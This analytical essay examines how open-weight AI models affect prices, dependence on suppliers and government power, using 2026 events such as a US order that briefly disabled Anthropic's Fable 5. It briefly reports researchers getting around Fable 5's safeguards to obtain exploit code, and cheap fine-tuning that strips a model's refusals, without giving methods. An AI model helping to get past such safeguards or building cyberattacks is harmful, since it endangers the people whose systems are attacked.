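| 22 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol | $4 / $20, for GPT-5.6 Sol | $2 / $10 |

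Anthropic also cancelled a 50% price increase for Claude Sonnet 5 that it had planned for September.

OpenAI's price cut may not have been a response to Moonshot's Kimi K3, despite the timing. *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026) reported the day before K3 came out on 16 July that OpenAI's chief executive was already considering a 75% cut. K3 was also fairly expensive, at $3 for input and $15 for output. OpenAI's mid-range model Terra cost less than K3 after OpenAI cut its price to $2 and $12, as ITHome's *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (2026) pointed out.

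DeepSeek probably put more pressure on the cheapest closed models. It had released V4 Flash in April at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. Woolf reproduces a chart from OpenAI's announcement that compares models by quality and cost per task. Without the 80% cut, Luna would have done worse on that chart than V4 Pro, another DeepSeek model.

There are other explanations for the cuts. OpenAI and Anthropic were competing with each other, and both announced lower prices on 22 September. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 took less computing to run than Opus 5, and OpenAI also credited greater efficiency. Customers had become more careful about their AI bills, according to Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026).

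Prices were already falling quickly too. Mozilla reports that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 over 45 months, which means it halved roughly every 7.6 months. At that rate, Luna's price would have fallen by about 10% in the five weeks between its launch and the cut. It actually fell by 80%, but the trend is only a rough guide because companies change prices in jumps.

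If open models were the main cause of the price cuts, the largest cuts should have come where open substitutes were closest. The first cuts fit this pattern, with OpenAI cutting Luna by 80% and Terra by 20% but leaving its best model alone. Later cuts fit it less well. The table shows no change for Fable 5.1, but Anthropic cut its charge for rereading earlier parts of a conversation by 75%. Coding agents reread so much that Woolf estimates this made the model 70% to 75% cheaper to use. Rivalry between the closed companies seems a better explanation for that cut, since OpenAI released a model of similar quality two days later.

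Open models probably forced down prices at the cheap end of the market and had less influence at the top. This supports the weak claim, but it doesn't show that prices will stay near cost, which the strong claim requires.

Meanwhile, some open models became more expensive. Moonshot charged more than 3.5 times as much for K3's output as for its predecessor's, and in August DeepSeek announced increases of 2.3 to 4.6 times for output. A shortage of chips could explain this, as in the earlier worked example, but K3 is also much larger than its predecessor and costs more to run. Once the weights are public, though, other hosts can charge less than the developer if they have spare chips.

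### Who runs them

Some hosts of open models, such as Groq and Together AI, specialise in running other companies' models quickly and cheaply. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer open models on their clouds. Nobody seems to have published how much open-model use runs on the large clouds, but it is probably a good deal, because five companies own most of the world's AI compute and some smaller hosts rent from them. A customer with sixteen hosts to choose from may therefore be relying on a smaller number of independent chip owners.

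Gateways could become powerful because they choose which host gets a request unless the customer specifies one. OpenRouter sends more requests to cheaper hosts by default, and it charged a 5.5% fee in late 2025. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy it. OpenRouter's power over prices looks limited so far. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that its revenue per token fell by about 60% as customers moved to cheaper Chinese models.

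Running an open model well is also difficult. In a survey for Mozilla, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production. The most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure or computing, at 27%, while only 17% said the models weren't good enough. This helps explain why customers pay more for closed models, which arrive ready to use. However, Mozilla advocates open AI, so it has reason to blame the tools instead of the models.

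### American companies and Chinese models

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. They had five main findings:

1. American companies already use these models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and American developers offer no comparable open alternative.
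3. Chinese developers owe much of their apparent progress to distilling American models.
4. The Chinese government supports open releases as a way to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.
5. The risks grow as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

The chairmen based their case studies on documents and briefings from three companies. Airbnb uses versions of Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's Kimi models.

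These examples are good evidence for the first finding, but weaker evidence of dependence. Airbnb and DoorDash run the models on computers in the United States or can choose who hosts them, and neither has paid a Chinese developer. Alibaba can't raise the price of Airbnb's copy or switch it off. DoorDash said that one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months to replace, but that it could replace most of the others almost immediately. This suggests that replacing an open model is usually much easier than removing Huawei's network equipment, which took years and which the chairmen use as a comparison.

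But customers can't leave if they don't know what they are using. The public learned which model Composer 2 was built on only after an independent developer identified it.

According to the report, someone with about $4,400 could cut the rate at which Z.ai's newest open model refused harmful requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. This is alarming because the model can build complete cyberattacks. It also means that people who have the weights can cheaply override at least some of the developer's choices, which limits the developer's power to encode its values.

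*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet Global Times, dismissed the inquiry in August as political and warned that it would raise American companies' costs. The chairmen have their own political interest in presenting China as a threat, but the companies' answers don't depend on that interest.

### What developers can still withhold

A developer can't withdraw a model that other people have already downloaded, but it can keep the next one closed or attach stricter terms. Since 2023, Meta's licence for its Llama models has required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The House chairmen say that new Chinese licences also require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They add that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's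 most advanced models.

Restrictions on large users could help disperse power. They let a small developer charge a cloud company that would otherwise sell the developer's model without paying, as Amazon did with free database software. But they also show that a developer can give a model away until it is popular and then start charging its largest users for new versions.

Developers have already moved both toward and away from open releases, but so far, when one has held back, others have released open models. Tully and colleagues partly blamed the fall in businesses' use of open models in 2025 on Meta, which had released no major Llama model since April. Meta resumed open releases in August 2026. In November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, as Bloomberg reported. Amazon published the weights of Ergo in December.

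Developers may not keep releasing open-weight models, because open release often loses money at first. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate that the short-term benefits of openness to developers cover less than half of its immediate costs, so they must expect some later reward. If that reward doesn't come, or if it depends on charging users who have few alternatives left, developers have a reason to stop releasing models openly.

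Open models may also depend on spending by others. Chinese developers rely on closed companies through distillation, so a price war that left those companies with less to spend on research could slow the progress of open models too. Artzi thinks Chinese developers probably also get help from their government's industrial policy, though it's hard to tell how much.

If a developer withholds the successor to an open model, the harm to a company using the old one depends on what the company uses it for. At the pace Mozilla measured, closed models can manage tasks about 4.5 times as long after a year, and an open model that stops improving falls behind by that much. Airbnb could probably keep summarising support calls with the old model, but Anysphere would need a new one to compete with other coding tools.

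## Open models and the power of governments

A company can usually replace an AI supplier that raises its prices, but it can't do so when a government orders the supplier to cut it off. The US government gave such an order in June 2026, and this is the best test so far of whether open models protect people against governments.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defending software against attack.

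Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* reports that, by several accounts, the order was the first export control on particular AI models.

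The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if the result is right, the order kept law-abiding customers from using Fable 5 while anyone could get the same ability from a free model that no order could recall.

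The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable new models. OpenAI waited twelve days for permission to release GPT-5.6 to the public, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026).

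Anthropic was already in dispute with the government. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by putting it on a supply chain blacklist (Dey, Dastin and Thomas, 2026, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). The government gave security as its reason for the June order, and nothing in these reports shows that the dispute caused it, but the power to switch off a company's best product gives a government strong leverage over that company.

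### What users of open models kept

The order worked because closed models run on computers that their developer controls or rents. An open model is harder to switch off, but how much harder depends on where it runs. Take a British hospital that uses AI to summarise patients' records:

| What the hospital uses | If Washington restricts the model | If Washington restricts the cloud company |
|---|---|---|
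| A closed American model | Loses it | Probably loses it |
| An open model on an American company's cloud | Keeps its copy, but the cloud company may have to stop running it | Keeps its copy, but needs another host |
| An open model on its own machines | Keeps using it | Keeps using it |

Even in the last case, the hospital would need new chips to expand, and the US government controls exports of the best ones. University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world’s most advanced AI* cites researchers' estimate that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI compute but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. On those figures, decisions made abroad could affect about 97% of the AI compute in Britain. Most British organisations that run large open models are therefore probably in the middle row of the table.

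Britain first asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). On 7 July a House of Commons committee warned that the country "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology (eWeek, *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*). In August the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent review of how losing frontier models would harm the economy and national security, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026).

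Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the UK Parliament that Britain should "build leverage in the stack", which means becoming hard to replace in some parts of AI production. Ministers don't plan to replace American AI with British AI. Narayan argued that settling for weaker models would compromise security, for instance in defence. This limits the value of open models as insurance, because a model that trails the best by four months may be fine for handling patients' records but less suitable for defending a power grid against an attacker with the best one.

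Washington had also stopped British officials from testing advanced American models. It reversed that decision in October, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). So in both cases, Washington decided when Britain regained access.

### Dissidents and police

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, argues that open models protect citizens from their own governments. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy, he describes a dissident who needs AI to plan a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her plans go to a company, where a government can demand them or a spy can steal them, whereas a model running on her own laptop keeps them there. Closed services also usually require a bank card, which many people under authoritarian rule don't have.

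Gladstein has helped activists use AI assistants to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for organising protests more securely. This is good evidence that activists find AI useful, but it doesn't show that any government lost power. He concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need. Many will have to rent a bigger computer and trust its owner. A private model also can't protect a group if the police seize the laptop or one of the members is an informer.

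China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, although people can still get its models from mirror sites or from one another. Gladstein's claim that nobody can stop people from downloading a model is therefore a little too strong. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), written for the digital rights group Access Now, argues more broadly that openness can give people more agency over AI. Small countries can likewise adapt an open model to their own languages and laws without asking its developer.

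The police can also download open models. In an interview with Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, Interconnects AI raised the worry that the US Department of War could use an open model for any purpose. Anthropic could refuse to let the military use Claude for domestic surveillance because it controlled access to Claude. The developer of an open model can write a similar ban into its licence, but it can't cut off a government that ignores the ban.

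A rough calculation shows how cheap surveillance could become. Suppose a government already collects the messages of 50 million people, who each write 5,000 tokens a day, or 250 billion in total. At 23 cents per million tokens, the average price of open models in Nagle and Yue's data, a model could read them all for $57,500 a day, or about $21 million a year. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees to watch a population of 16 million. Needing so many people used to limit what a police state could do, partly because officers can refuse orders or leak them.

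A dissident and the police may have the same open model, but only the police can demand phone records and make arrests. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, but governments can buy compute or order its owners to cooperate. Large computing sites are also hard to hide, as Bitcoin miners in China found when the government banned mining in 2021.

Closing the models wouldn't remove this threat. China can train its own, and Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and hands only to China's army and security ministry. Open weights probably matter most to those who can't train a good model themselves, including dissidents and small democracies but also poor dictatorships.

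### Would open weights drive out private investment?

Ball, now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, expects open models to make governments more powerful in another way. In July he called them "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex" (investment in things like data centres) (cloudmagazin (2026)). If a free rival soon matches every new model, he reasons, companies can't recover what they spend on training. The result would be what he called "full AI communism", in which only states pay for the best models and provide AI as public infrastructure.

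A month earlier, Ball had written in an essay quoted by Willison (2026) that labs recover most of their costs in the first few months after a release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. For a model to pay for itself during its lead, its monthly margin times the length of the lead in months must at least equal its development cost. A hypothetical model that costs $4 billion and earns a margin of $1 billion a month needs a lead of four months, about what Epoch estimated for early 2026. If a government order took 19 days out of that lead, the model would fall more than $600 million short.

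Coin Center, an American group that campaigns for cryptocurrency, answered that nobody called Linux communist, though it also destroyed the profits of closed competitors. Ball replied that frontier AI needs far more capital than ordinary software. The internet also needed far more, according to Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China*. The protocols were free, but private companies paid for the cables and data centres and earned their profits from infrastructure and services.

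Ball is right that Linux is a poor comparison, because many companies can each pay for a small part of it, while a model takes a huge sum of money to build before anyone can use it. The internet is a better comparison, but the owners of its cables could charge for access, while the developer of an open model gives away the part that cost the most.

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, sees a contradiction in Ball's position. Stout argues that customers will keep paying for frontier models if they value them, and that if they don't, they have judged the models not worth the price. But both of Ball's claims can be true, because customers may value a better model highly and still not pay enough in four months to cover its cost.

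So far investment hasn't fallen. The largest data centre owners were still raising their spending steeply in 2026, even though open models had been close behind the leading ones for well over a year. This counts against Ball's prediction, but not decisively, because those data centres can also run open models, and investors may expect the leading labs to pull further ahead.

If sales of closed models did stop paying for training, companies that sell chips or cloud services would still have a reason to fund models and give them away. States would probably pay for some models too, as China seems to do already. Artzi thinks frontier start-ups should worry if China keeps funding models, because their apps alone can hardly justify their valuations. Ball's scenario would therefore more likely leave the frontier dependent on a few owners of compute and on the Chinese government, which would be a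 serious concentration of power but not communism.

### Models that nobody can recall

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says it stops the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier applied to every user at once because every request passes through Anthropic's servers. The company also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks.

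A developer can publish a classifier with an open model's weights, but users can run the model without it, and the developer can't withdraw the model or see how they use it. Even the July letter acknowledges that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

Some people would therefore restrict the most capable open models before release. In a statement Anthropic published in late July, Amodei says the company has never advocated a ban on open weights, and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression, which applies whether or not the weights are public. He also worries that criminals or terrorists will misuse powerful models, and thinks open weights may carry more risk of this.

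Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover cyber and biological risks and whether a model behaves as intended. He wants the same rule for everyone, but it would probably bind open developers more tightly, because a closed developer can fix a problem that the tests missed, so a regulator can be more lenient with it.

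The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models about as capable as the attackers'. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that the safeguards on closed models can stop people from finding and fixing flaws in their own systems. Safeguards blocked Hugging Face in this way when it investigated the July break-in. It ran a Chinese open model on its own computers instead, so the stolen passwords never left those computers. Stout argues that nobody will buy a $200-a-month subscription to protect each of the world's billions of devices.

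Amodei replies that defenders don't always gain more than attackers. His objection is strongest in biology, where preparing a defence against a new disease takes years even in the best case. The signatories are more convincing about software, where a company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, though some owners will install it late. The balance probably differs by field, which is a good reason to test for particular dangers instead of treating all open models alike.

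Restrictions could also concentrate power. Stout warns that a ban would legally protect a few American companies from competition. Amodei agrees that banning Chinese models would shield American companies, but says this was never his aim. Mandatory testing would protect them less, but whoever runs the tests could delay a competitor or punish a developer that had refused to serve the army. After the June order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called for a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. Such a process would help, provided that a developer can challenge a decision in court before losing its lead.

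### What a ban could achieve

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models. US law makes a ban difficult. Stout explains that putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List, the government's export blacklist, restricts what Americans may send to the developer but not what they may download from it. Export rules generally don't cover freely available software. The main law on economic sanctions exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

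The government has a stronger case when it regulates purchases and services. It could bar its contractors from using Chinese models, for example, or restrict the companies that host them. These measures would reduce use by law-abiding businesses but do little to stop criminals, as Amodei points out.

Stopping a model before its release is more effective, but only if other developers don't publish a similar one. Suppose five developers in other countries could match it, and each has a 30% chance of releasing the weights within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A national rule would therefore mostly delay the release of such a model, perhaps by a few months. The delay can be valuable if defenders get the model first and use the time to repair their software, as Anthropic's partners do with Mythos.

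Amodei concludes that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks China may agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, because it would be in danger too.

China could also limit releases, and has reportedly considered doing so. Beijing could enforce such a limit far more easily than Washington could enforce a ban on Chinese models, because it would act before the weights were public. Existing copies would keep working, but countries that had chosen Chinese models to avoid depending on Washington would depend on Beijing for new ones.

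### Public compute and guaranteed access

Governments could also help people pay for the computers that open models need. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points out that research funders sometimes pay for training a model but rarely for running a finished one. The Bennett School's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) recommends that Britain combine open models with public compute and have its institutions adopt them.

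A government could give 55 million adults basic access to an open model, at 10,000 tokens each per day, for about $46 million a year at the price in the surveillance example. Agents that work for hours use far more tokens. At 10 million tokens per person per day, the bill would be $46 billion a year, close to what OpenAI committed to compute in 2026. So a medium-sized country can afford to offer every adult a simple assistant, but not a team of agents, at least at 2025 prices. Training new models in a research commons like the one Konwinski proposes would be a separate expense.

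Whoever runs public compute can see what people ask and decide who may use it, so it would be unsafe for Gladstein's dissident to plan a protest on a state computer. A university or an independent foundation would be a safer operator than a ministry, though it would still depend on the government for money. If the machines belong to an American cloud company, public funding does little to reduce dependence on Washington.

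Governments could instead require AI companies to serve all lawful customers on equal terms. This would help a start-up whose supplier is also its competitor, but it wouldn't have helped anyone in June, because the government that would enforce the rule was the one that cut off access.

A promise from the US government might be worth more to other countries than a contract with a company. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) presents a white paper that favours guarantees negotiated between governments. The US could break such a promise in an emergency, when Britain would need it most, but would be less likely to do so if Britain had something to withhold in return. An open model already running on British-owned machines doesn't depend on anyone's promise, but it will gradually fall behind unless someone keeps publishing better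 ones.
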